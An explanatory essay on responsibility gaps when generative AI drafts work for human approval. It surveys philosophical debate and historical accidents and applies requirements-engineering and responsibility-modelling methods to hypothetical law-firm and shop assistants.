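# Responsibility gaps when generative AI works alongside people: how they arise and how requirements analysis finds them

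## What a responsibility gap is and how generative AI opens one

A responsibility gap exists when someone should answer for an outcome, but no person or organisation can fairly be required to. Philosophers of technology first used the term for machines that learn. Software engineers have since adopted it because generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) is now built into ordinary office software, where it drafts work that people then approve.

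*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical law firm assistant that reads a draft contract clause by clause, flags risks and proposes revisions. A paralegal reviews the suggestions and passes the contract to a senior lawyer, who oversees the process but seldom deals with individual suggestions. Suppose one revision caps a supplier's liability at one month's fees when the client needed a year's. The paralegal approves it and the client signs. When the supplier fails, the client can claim only a twelfth of what it should have been able to.

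Everyone involved has a reason to deny responsibility. The paralegal can say that the wording looked like sound drafting and that nothing on the screen showed where it came from. The senior lawyer relied on the paralegal's check. The firm bought the product and employs nobody who could evaluate its model. The vendor never saw the contract and told customers in its terms to have a professional review the output. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* describes much the same arrangement in a hospital, where the developer never saw the patient, the clinician may not understand how the model reached its output, and the hospital may lack the expertise to judge what it bought.

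Some of these excuses are better than others. If even one of them fails, there is no gap, because a person or firm is responsible but unwilling to admit it. Much of the work is distinguishing real gaps from such cases.

### What it takes to hold someone responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out three conditions for moral responsibility that most philosophical accounts share. The person must have helped cause the outcome, must have known or been in a position to know what might follow, and must have been free to act otherwise. Writers on AI often combine the causal and freedom conditions under the word "control", since we excuse people who could not have made things go differently.

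The paralegal's case shows how the conditions depend on each other. She partly caused the outcome, because she approved the clause. She also had formal control, since she could have rejected it. But that control depended on her knowledge, because she could not reliably reject bad clauses without being able to tell which ones were bad.

Computers made these conditions harder to meet long before offices used machine learning. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. So many people contributed that it is hard to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Lack of knowledge was also a problem. One operator testified that she had grown used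 to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so she missed the one that did. People can also trust a machine too much. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced Aegis system, had information they lacked.

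Neither disaster is clearly a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in cases of many hands, many of the people involved could have acted differently. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr says that if someone is responsible and we do not know who, that is a problem of investigation. A gap exists only if a complete investigation would find nobody responsible.

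### Matthias's argument about learning machines

The claim that learning machines produce such cases goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument starts from the operating manual, which states what a machine will do in normal use. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for using it within those limits. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual. You are at fault if you burn your house down with one, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

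Sometimes neither party had control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents.

He then supposes that the vehicle can learn. It stores images of the terrain it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle based its decision on images it gathered after landing. In a second example, an office tower's lifts learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a good deal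 of money is lost. The lifts had changed their own parameters in use, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this result.

The examples rest on an account of what programmers lose as their methods change. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction, and any error is the programmer's own. An expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, still stores its knowledge in a form that people can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and its makers can find out what it has learned only by giving it test inputs and observing what it does. A system that keeps learning by trial and error while in service must make errors to improve, so its maker has to permit them. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from "coder" to "creator" of software organisms.

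Matthias thinks that in a growing number of cases a human supervisor cannot restore the lost control. Sometimes the machine has better information than its supervisor, and sometimes it works too fast to supervise, as when it controls sixteen lifts serving ninety floors. Another of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no senior pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would remove the reason for having the machine. He concludes that giving up such machines is unrealistic and that blaming people who lacked control is unjust, so the responsibility gap remains.

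Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning, which weakens his argument. People choose to put an unpredictable machine into service, and they can foresee the general risks even if they cannot foresee the particular failure. Some philosophers go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. Two decades later, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that he does not regard it as an engineering fact that everyone must accept.

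The law firm differs from Matthias's examples in two ways. The lifts changed after delivery, whereas the model behind a contract assistant usually keeps the same weights until the vendor releases an update. This difference is the less important one, because a gap may not depend on learning in use. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that some later writers trace it to a system's opacity or complexity instead, and a large language model is both opaque and complex. The more important difference is that the law firm has two competent people in a position to check the assistant's work, while Matthias's machines mostly run without anyone like that, so any gap in the firm would open despite human review.

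### What generative AI adds

One reason review becomes harder is that errors do not show in fluent text. A language model builds a passage from likely continuations of the text so far, and a wrong clause appears in the same assured legal English as a right one. The Therac-25 displayed error messages, but a contract assistant displays none for a wrong clause because the software detects no failure. Mao and colleagues say the paralegal in their hypothetical case has little besides surface plausibility by which to judge the text. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, adds that people tend to treat coherent, responsive output as the work of someone who means it, even when they know that no one does, and may then defer to it or relax their guard. Both arguments are based on how the systems work and how people read, not on counts of the errors that reviewers miss.

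Output also varies from run to run because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random in line with those probabilities. The same contract submitted twice can come back with different revisions, so no one can write an operating manual that specifies what the assistant will do with a given clause. A vendor can publish an accuracy rate instead, but Matthias rejected this answer for lifts because a statistic about how most lifts perform is no guarantee against a particular error. If the assistant gets 98 clauses in 100 right, a contract of 200 clauses will contain four bad ones on average, and the accuracy rate does not help the paralegal find them. Variation also makes harm harder to investigate, because an investigator who reruns the contract may get a good clause. A firm can partly remedy this by logging every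 output and keeping the model version and settings fixed.

Users cannot inspect the reasoning either, and have even less access to it than the makers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from American courts, where judges consulted risk scores for sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was a trade secret. Unlike those tools, a generative assistant can print a rationale. Klenk sees promise in designing systems to disclose the assumptions and constraints behind an output, which might make responsibility clearer. But the rationale is another piece of fluent text that the paralegal has to judge, so how much it helps depends on whether she can check it against something outside the model, such as a statute or a precedent.

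Speed also makes oversight difficult. AIhub warns of autonomous systems that act before human oversight can intercept them. A draft contract is less dangerous in that respect because it waits for approval, but the reviewer may not have enough time to check it. An assistant may produce 200 suggestions in a few minutes, and at ten minutes each the paralegal would need more than 33 hours to check them properly. Matthias put supervision that is impossible in principle and supervision that is impossible for economic reasons in the same sentence. The difference matters for assigning responsibility, because a firm can change how many contracts a paralegal reviews in a week but not how long a radio signal takes to reach Mars. Whoever sets the paralegal's workload may have to answer for it. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* makes the related legal point that the nearest human operator may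 be the wrong one to hold liable.

Finally, generative software can speak in a person's name. *Avatars as Proxies* (Sweeney, 2023) examines digital figures that both represent a person and act in that person's place. Someone who casts your vote at a council meeting does both, and the vote counts as yours, whereas a friend who keeps your place in a queue replaces you without representing you. An avatar that did both would make its owner answerable for its acts, even in situations where it could not determine what the owner would have done. Sweeney calls this an epistemic gap. On this account someone does answer for the avatar's acts, but that person may have to answer for things they would never have done.

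Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, examines avatars that run on generative models and replicate a real person, who controls them part of the time. Such an avatar might translate a lecture as its owner speaks. The owner reaches a previously inaccessible audience but gives up the choice of words. Constantinescu calls this the proxy-control paradox, in which people give up control of the process to gain control over the outcome. The "proxy gap" arises because both knowledge and control are impaired, so there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

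The gap does not open every time. Constantinescu holds that the user still answers if four conditions hold together:

- The user understands that the model will shape, and often take over, what the avatar says and does.
- The training data reflect the user's own values and goals, and the user had a real choice of system.
- The user can step in and veto an action along the way.
- The system does in fact give the user more control over the outcome, without malfunctions or risks that the supplier failed to disclose.

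If the user does not meet a condition for responsibility, the organisation that deployed the avatar may be responsible instead. If it cannot fairly be held responsible either, there is a responsibility gap. Users may misjudge their own responsibility. Constantinescu cites an experiment by Aymerich-Franch, Kishore and Slater in which a robot avatar insulted someone in the participant's voice, without any input from the participant, and participants felt guilty and wanted to apologise.

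Mao and colleagues apply the term to generative software in general, which is more than Constantinescu argued for. A contract assistant does not replicate a person, so by design it fails the condition about personal training data, yet it would be strange to excuse every lawyer who uses one. The conditions about understanding and veto apply much better, and an assistant that sends email under a lawyer's signature comes close to the original case. Such an assistant also raises a problem that Löhr describes: a statement or promise creates an obligation to a particular hearer, so somebody owes something to a client who receives a false assurance. Löhr would rather broaden the notion of responsibility so that the chatbot itself can bear it, which may suit a theory of language but leaves the client with nobody to claim from.

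### Finding the gap on paper

Most of the excuses in the law firm concern things somebody could have settled before the assistant went live: who checks a clause, what they can see, and how long they have. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that responsibility gaps come from how people structure delegation, not from complexity. Its cases range from the bronze giant Talos to the Golem, so it offers little evidence about software, but its explanation fits the law firm well. It also suggests turning to requirements analysis, in which engineers plan who will do what.

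That discipline is requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do and why. Axel van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) gives the standard definitions of its basic terms. A goal is an objective that the system should achieve, where "the system" includes the people and devices around the software. For example, safe rail travel requires on-board controllers, station computers and passengers to cooperate. An actor (van Lamsweerde's word is "agent") is any person, organisation or piece of software that can take on a goal. A goal model is a diagram or list that breaks large goals into smaller ones until a single actor can take on each. Analysts find smaller goals by asking how to achieve a goal, and larger ones by asking why anyone wants it. Other notations focus on the relations between actors. In the i* framework, as the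 University of Toronto describes it, actors relate to each other through goals to achieve, tasks to perform and resources to supply.

For the law firm, the top goal might be that clients sign no harmful clause and hear quickly if they have signed one. A first breakdown of this goal could look like this.

| Smaller goal | Actor | Van Lamsweerde's term |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every clause that puts the client at risk | Assistant | Requirement |
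| Reject any revision that is wrong in law or against the client's instructions | Paralegal | Assumption |
| Confirm that the finished contract meets professional standards | Senior lawyer | Assumption |
| Trace a harmful clause to its source and tell the client | Nobody yet | None |

Van Lamsweerde uses the word "requirement" only for goals that software must meet. A goal that a person must meet is an assumption, because the software cannot enforce it and the designers can only hope that rules and habits will lead people to meet it. The paralegal's check, which everyone else in the firm relied on, was an assumption in this sense. Work on human oversight needs a broader definition, in which a requirement is a checkable statement of what a system, or a person working with it, must do. Under that definition, the firm has to write down the paralegal's check and ask whether it is possible.

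A breakdown of this kind supports the argument that the actors will meet the large goal if they meet all the smaller ones. In the table, that argument can fail because nobody has the last goal and because the paralegal has a goal she may be unable to meet, given what she can see and the hours she has. Naming an actor in the middle column also does not settle who should answer for the result. In a goal model, "responsibility" means causal responsibility, the task of making something happen or preventing it, which software or a person can hold. Consequential responsibility means taking the blame or the credit, and only a person, a role or an organisation can hold it.

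Either fault is easy to fix at this stage. An ownerless goal needs an owner, and an impossible one needs a change in the design, such as showing the legal source beside each suggestion or giving the paralegal fewer contracts. If the fault is discovered only after a client has lost money and made a claim, everyone involved has an interest in interpreting the arrangement in their own favour, and the records may not exist because nobody asked for them. Klenk adds that organisations are adopting generative AI so quickly that it may become entrenched before anyone has examined it, and bad effects are then hard to reverse. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* likewise treats responsibility as a design problem to solve before deployment, and calls for a named owner for six functions, including checking outputs, detecting harm and keeping an audit trail.

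An analyst first decides what will count as a gap, then lists the responsibilities around the system and who holds each. The analyst next describes the AI component and the people who work with it, and pairs the two to produce a list of suspected gaps. For each one, the analyst tests whether the person named can do what the duty requires, and whether anyone could have prevented the outcome. The analyst then considers suppliers, employers and legal duties, which often reveal an answerable party missed earlier. Only then does it make sense to write requirements that close the remaining gaps, with extra care for AI agents, meaning software that takes many steps with tools before a person looks. Mao and colleagues provide the describing and pairing steps and a way to get from them to requirements, while the tests come from older requirements research. Mao and colleagues tried their method mainly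 on students and never on a live industrial project, so anyone who relies on it also has to ask how well it works.

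## Deciding what will count as a gap

The law firm's lost claim involves a responsibility gap under some definitions but not others. If a gap means that nobody is to blame, there may be none, because whoever gave the paralegal 200 clauses to check in a day may be at fault. If it means that nobody can tell the client why the contract capped the supplier's liability at one month's fees, there probably is one, since neither the firm nor the vendor can explain how the model arrived at that figure. If it means that the client gets no compensation, the answer may depend on the firm's insurance. Two analysts could disagree about whether the same firm has a gap without noticing that they define the term differently.

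Philosophers have the same trouble. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". An older and finer division is more practical for someone examining a real workplace.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsibility" has several meanings, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes four of them and describes a gap for each.

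| Kind of gap | What is missing | Example with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame for a wrong | An assistant inserts a ruinous clause, and the lawyer, the firm and the vendor all have a valid excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons to the people affected | A doctor signs a treatment plan that a model drafted and cannot tell the patient why it favours one drug |
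| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decision to those entitled to judge it | A public hospital ranks its waiting list from a vendor's AI summaries and cannot explain the order to a regulator |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | A manager buys a drafting assistant to save hours and thinks that errors are somebody else's concern |

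Matthias wrote about culpability, and most of the later debate follows him. Culpability gaps matter partly because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and because victims are less likely to receive compensation. Moral accountability is milder. It is the ordinary expectation that people will explain their actions when asked, often with no thought of blame. A doctor who uses a model may have done nothing wrong and still be unable to explain her decision to her patient. The model's opacity is one cause, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point to vendors who understand their product and keep its workings secret for commercial reasons.

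Public accountability adds a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question an official, pass judgement and impose consequences. Automation weakens this accountability by moving discretion from the case officer who met the citizen to the software engineers and data analysts who configure the system, often at a private company that owes the public no explanation. The case officer now applies the system's output. In some US states, contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. A more transparent model would not have helped much if the contractor still refused to explain them.

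Active responsibility concerns the future, while the other three kinds concern what people owe after something has happened. It can fail because people don't recognise an obligation, or because they recognise it and lack the skill or the will to meet it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the laws of war but use a new weapon illegally because they have had too little training and are under pressure from their superiors. The paralegal is in a similar position if she knows that she must reject bad clauses but also knows that her manager counts the contracts she clears. Before a system is built, an analyst can look for this kind of gap directly but has to predict the others from it.

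### Nobody, somebody unknown, or the wrong person

People also use "responsibility gap" for three different situations, and the death of Elaine Herzberg illustrates all of them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed her in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. According to Löhr, many philosophers saw a responsibility gap in this case. On their reading, nobody is responsible, because neither the driver nor the company could have anticipated the accident and avoided it in any obvious way.

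It is also possible that somebody among the engineers, managers and regulators was responsible but outsiders cannot work out who. Neither Löhr nor Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, counts this as a gap. The remedy is also different, because better records would help an investigator find a responsible person but cannot make anyone responsible if nobody was.

In the end, the law held the safety driver responsible, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blaming only the driver is too simple. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had let it do so to attract technology companies, so both seem to share the blame.

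In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in the driver's position, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had only limited control over it. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and coolant drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

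Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save money. The operators made wrong decisions because they had wrong information, and other people had decided what information they would get.

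The paralegal could easily be blamed in the same way. Her name is on the approval, the firm could dismiss her, and the matter would look closed. An analyst who checked only that every task had a name beside it would find nothing wrong. A usable definition therefore has to include the word "fairly", to test whether the named person could reasonably have done better with the time and information available. If she could not, somebody else may still be answerable, such as the manager who set her workload. So a moral crumple zone can hide a real gap or shield the person who is to blame.

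### The case that there are no gaps

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for responsibility gaps at all. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) rejects the idea that technology creates such a gap, which is assumed both by those who want a moratorium on AI and by those who hope to bridge the gap. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a richer and more flexible practice than checking who had control and foresight, and thinks it can adapt to new kinds of machine. Löhr attributes to Tigard and others the simpler objection that the supposed examples are either accidents for which we would not expect anyone to take the blame, or cases where the company should have tested more or the driver should have paid more attention.

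This is a fair warning against calling every misfortune a gap. It is less persuasive when a chatbot gives a client a false assurance, because somebody still owes the client something. And even if our practices can adapt, a particular firm may not have adapted its own, and someone there still has to decide who will answer the client.

Königs allows that gaps might exist but asks those who argue for them to show when they occur. He defines a gap as a case where a system's autonomy is the reason nobody can justly be blamed for what it does. He imagines an engineer who builds an unpredictable autonomous vehicle, makes no effort to anticipate the risks, and sends it out, where it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was, and so is anyone else who acts recklessly or maliciously. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone took due care, and Königs complains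 that nobody has specified what those cases look like.

Königs also argues that gaps of this restricted kind would do little harm. People would still have an incentive to take care, because on his account careless people remain blameworthy. This is his response to the usual fear that people will become careless if they cannot justly face blame, claims for damages or punishment. The philosopher Robert Sparrow claims that using weapons disrespects the dead if nobody can answer for the killings. Königs replies that respect can take other forms, the best of which is to avoid killing people.

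In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne replies that it is contradictory to say a responsibility gap exists but is not a problem. He argues that an absence of responsibility is bad by definition, just as a calamity that bothers nobody is not a calamity. The dispute is partly about what the word "gap" means. Königs had already said that if the definition includes being a problem, he would deny that gaps exist, and Champagne would regard that as progress.

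Champagne's more substantial objection is that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do, so it makes no sense to call its makers careless about a particular act. But he means autonomy in a strict sense that resembles free will, which a contract assistant doesn't have. A firm that knows the assistant's error rate can foresee some bad clauses in a long contract and can arrange for someone to look for them. Königs therefore has the stronger argument on this point, at least for office software.

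Königs's case is weakest where it relies on "due care". Simpson and Müller, two other sceptics, compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, while people disagree about what they are for AI. Experts should not settle the question alone, because they may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect when a well-informed outsider would disagree. Courts hearing medical negligence cases have moved away from relying exclusively on professional opinion for that reason. Königs concedes that it is hard to say how much effort the engineer should have made. Similarly, a law firm has no settled standard for how many AI-drafted clauses one paralegal can check in a day, so it can be unclear whether the firm took due care.

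In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that harm caused by these machines is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They hold that the real question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, rather than who is to blame. This is useful for thinking about the assistant's error rate, but it doesn't identify whom the client should call.

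### Many hands

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, deflates the idea differently, arguing that the gap is real but has little to do with AI. On this view, it is largely the older problem of many hands, familiar from the Therac-25 overdoses. Pollution is a standard example, since no one's share seems large enough to justify holding them liable. Public data systems are another, because a record passes through several organisations, each makes a small error or addition, and the citizen harmed by the result does not know where to complain.

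Llorca Albareda considers the possible views of what an AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, then it belongs to a group of people and machines that may be responsible collectively. If it cannot bear responsibility, whether or not it counts as a moral agent, the responsibility has to lie with the people around it, which is the problem of many hands again. Llorca Albareda accepts that AI still brings new things to be responsible for, such as training databases and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technology.

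Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, but they think AI adds technical opacity, which makes it harder for each contributor to foresee the result. Königs keeps the problem of many hands out of his example by stipulating that a single engineer designs, programs and operates the vehicle. An analyst can do the same with the law firm to help separate the effects of divided work from those of the technology, by imagining that one person chose the assistant, set the workload, checked the clauses and approved the contract. If that person would be at fault for the liability cap, the problem is how the firm divided the work. If that person would still have a good excuse, the model's unpredictability or opacity is probably part of the cause.

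Explaining a responsibility gap as an old problem of how work is organised changes little for the client, who still bears a loss that nobody answers for. The explanation is encouraging for the analyst, though, because a firm can reorganise its work much more easily than it can make a language model predictable.

### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that we should sometimes want a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because moral considerations conflict and every option wrongs somebody. People cope by pretending that the choice was not tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the consequences. Handing the choice to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody will answer for the result in the usual way.

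A hospital with one intensive care bed and two patients who need it faces a tragic choice, but a law firm checking a liability clause does not, because the clause was simply wrong. Somebody at the hospital still has to decide which choices are tragic enough to delegate, and the family of the patient who did not get the bed will still ask why. Danaher gives a reason to relieve a doctor of blame for a particular choice, but excusing the hospital from explaining how it makes such choices would take a further argument.

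### A defect on either view

Someone writing requirements can act without settling any of this. A duty that nobody holds is a defect in the requirements, and so is a duty whose holder cannot perform it. In the law firm's list of goals, nobody holds the duty to trace harmful clauses, and the paralegal cannot perform the check assigned to them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would object to these defects because the defects breach their tracing condition. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use must know what the system can and cannot do, and must understand and be able to fulfil their own role. A doctor who has to account to patients for her decisions must therefore remain able to explain them. Königs could call it careless to go live with a known defect. The firm would then be to blame and there would be no gap, but it would still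 have to make the same repair. On Llorca Albareda's view, giving each duty to someone who can perform it is a sensible response to the problem of many hands.

This working rule will flag some cases that are not responsibility gaps, because a court might find somebody answerable anyway. Checking them takes the analyst a little time. More seriously, the rule can miss harm that occurs even though every duty had a capable holder who carried it out. The firm can decide beforehand who will explain such harm and who will pay for it. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) make a similar recommendation for opaque AI in healthcare, that those involved voluntarily take some responsibility for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. If a hospital follows Danaher and leaves a choice without anyone to blame, it should record that decision and who made it, so that nobody later mistakes it for an oversight.

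It also helps to note which of the four kinds of responsibility each duty serves, because the kind affects what the person holding the duty needs. A paralegal who must catch bad clauses needs time and legal sources, while a lawyer who must explain a bad clause to a client needs a log of what the assistant wrote and who approved it.

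## Listing the responsibilities and who holds each

Long before generative AI, computer scientists who studied hospitals and emergency services had a way to find duties an organisation had neglected. *Responsibility modelling as a technique for organisational requirements definition* (Dobson and Strens, 1993) divided obligations into those people must carry out and those an IT system could take over. Later researchers developed the idea into responsibility assignment modelling, which Sommerville describes in *Models for Responsibility Assignment* (2007). The analyst charts who is responsible for what in a system of people and software, then looks for duties that are missing or badly assigned. Sommerville uses diagrams, but a table is enough for a small team.

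Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI assistant to help answer customers' emails. The assistant looks up the customer's order and the shop's refund policy, then drafts a reply. An adviser edits or approves the draft, and it goes out under the adviser's name. Staff might say that the assistant writes the emails and the advisers are responsible for them, but that description is too vague to be useful when a reply promises a refund that the shop doesn't give.

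### Doing a task and answering for it

For each duty, the analyst records who carries it out (causal responsibility) and who takes the blame or credit (consequential responsibility). These are often different people. In a British hospital that Sommerville and his colleagues observed, a bed manager was accountable for getting incoming patients into beds, but an admissions secretary allocated the beds and ward nurses recorded which ones were free. Colleagues can swap tasks among themselves, but changing who is accountable for a result requires a management decision and, in a regulated field, sometimes the approval of an outside body.

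Software can appear only in the column for who carries out the task. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They also hold that it is not a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act differently. They therefore reject talk of transferring moral duties to AI. Such talk can help a company avoid its own duties. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds a practical reason. People take more care when they know their actions can affect their own future. When an AI system makes a mistake, the response happens around the system and never reaches the process that chose the action.

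Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, explore a larger role for software, in which programs can explain their actions to others and improve as a result. Such an assistant would help anyone investigating a bad reply. But their survey of the subject describes accountability as also including remedies such as compensation, which the assistant cannot pay. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes an arrangement that fits both points, in which the records may show that an AI agent carried out a task while an identifiable person or role accepts the remaining risk.

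### Turning a vague duty into something checkable

Organisations usually state consequential responsibilities broadly. Sommerville's example is a security officer who is "responsible for all aspects of building security". He restates this as goals, one of which is that no unauthorised person should enter a controlled area. He breaks that goal down into smaller ones, such as keeping the perimeter secure and detecting intruders. Each goal needs at least one process, which is the work somebody does to meet it. For example, a janitor checks every two hours outside working hours that the doors are locked.

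Each goal also needs evidence. For the security officer, this could be a log of who came and went, and reports of forced entry or unlocked doors. Without it, nobody can judge whether the officer did what people could reasonably expect. If the staff followed the procedure and an intruder still got in, Sommerville would not blame them, though the person who designed or authorised the procedure might be at fault.

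In the furniture shop, the team lead is "responsible for the quality of replies". One goal within that duty is that no reply promises something the refund policy forbids. The process is that an adviser compares the draft with the policy and the customer's order before approving it. As evidence of this check, the record of the adviser's approval proves only that the adviser clicked a button. A log of the adviser's edits and the policy pages they opened would be better evidence, though still imperfect.

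The analyst builds the full list by identifying every actor, including the software, and asking the human actors what they are responsible for. The analyst writes down the goals and evidence, then the processes, and checks that the two sets agree. Sommerville recommends paying particular attention to who takes over when something goes wrong.

### Six vulnerabilities

Sommerville uses the term "responsibility vulnerability" for a situation that can lead someone to fail to carry out a duty, and so cause the wider system to fail. He names six types.

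- An unassigned responsibility has no holder. A newspaper publishes AI-written summaries, and nobody has the job of correcting one after it appears.
- A duplicated responsibility has two holders who each act on it, perhaps in different ways. Two departments write instructions for the same chatbot, one allowing refunds for 30 days and the other for 14.
- An uncommunicated responsibility has a holder who doesn't know about it. Hospital policy says the duty pharmacist checks AI-drafted discharge letters, but nobody has told the night staff.
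- A misassigned responsibility has a holder without the competence or resources for it. A marketing assistant who cannot read Japanese approves a model's Japanese translation.
- An overloaded holder could carry out any one of their duties but not all of them. A programmer has to review the output of five coding assistants while also dealing with outages.
- A fragile responsibility has no backup holder. Only one employee can switch off a chatbot, and she is on holiday when it starts quoting the wrong prices.

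Unassigned duties are common where designers have planned for normal operation and forgotten the exceptions. Lock, Sommerville and Storer, in *Responsibility Modelling* (2011), found that the flood plan for Carlisle, in northern England, called for evacuations but gave no agency the job of collecting information about the evacuees. According to Simpson (2017), in *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis*, every organisation involved had assumed that the information would already exist. Simpson also cautions that someone who knew the field well might have found many of the problems in the early case studies without a model.

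An analyst can find unassigned and fragile duties by looking for empty cells and missing backups. Duplication is harder to see because duties with different names may overlap. The analyst can find a duty that nobody has communicated only by talking to the person who supposedly holds it. Simpson wrote software to check responsibility models but could not automate either of these last two checks. His software does flag overload, by default when an actor is needed for more than four duties. That count would miss an adviser whose only duty is to check drafts 120 times a day, unless the analyst gave the duty extra weight.

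### Who has the authority

Every duty also needs an authority, someone who can judge whether the holder carried it out and can reassign it. Sommerville describes two ways this can conflict with the management structure. One is responsibility without authority, as when a manager has to cut costs but head office makes all the staffing decisions. Similarly, a head teacher might answer for AI-written school reports but be unable to change the tool's settings. The other is conflicting authorities, which could happen if a compliance officer requires advisers to check every draft against the policy while the advisers' manager ranks them by replies per hour.

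The hospital had conflicting authorities. A directorate manager was in charge of bed allocation, but the nurses who updated the bed database reported to a nursing director in a different branch of the organisation. The nurses put patients before record-keeping, so the updates came late or not at all. The hospital postponed routine operations when it ran short of beds, so nurses sometimes deliberately left a free bed off the database to save it for a patient waiting for an operation such as a knee replacement. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager phoned the wards or walked round looking for one. Sommerville concluded that better software would almost certainly not have made the database accurate.

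A chart based on job descriptions would not have shown any of this. The researchers learned it only by watching and talking to the staff. The same applies to work with generative AI. An analyst who watched the furniture shop's advisers on a busy afternoon might find them approving drafts without reading them, even if the procedure requires them to read each one.

### Sharing and delegating

Sommerville distinguishes three ways that several actors can share a duty. In joint responsibility, the holders decide among themselves how to do the work, as when three people produce a newsletter. In divided responsibility, the holder depends on the circumstances. A junior doctor on night duty treats most patients but must call a senior colleague for cases beyond the junior's competence. In delegated responsibility, one holder passes some or all of the work to another but still answers for the result.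 A university admissions officer, for example, may let a secretary decide on applicants with standard qualifications.

All three change when one of the parties is software. If an adviser and an assistant write a reply jointly, the assistant cannot take half the blame, so people have to answer for the whole reply. If the assistant handles routine questions and an adviser handles complaints, something has to identify the complaints. The junior doctor can notice when a case is beyond their ability, but an assistant may write a confident reply to an email it should have passed on. The list therefore also needs to include looking for complaints that the assistant treated as routine.

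The advisers used to write the replies, but their manager delegated that work to the assistant and gave them the new duty of checking its drafts. On Sommerville's account, the manager therefore answers for the decision to use the assistant and for how well it drafts, while the advisers can answer at most for their checks. Simpson reports an earlier worry about "buck passing", in which people mean to delegate only the work but the blame goes with it. Since the assistant cannot take the blame, the blame is likely to fall on the adviser whose name is on the email.

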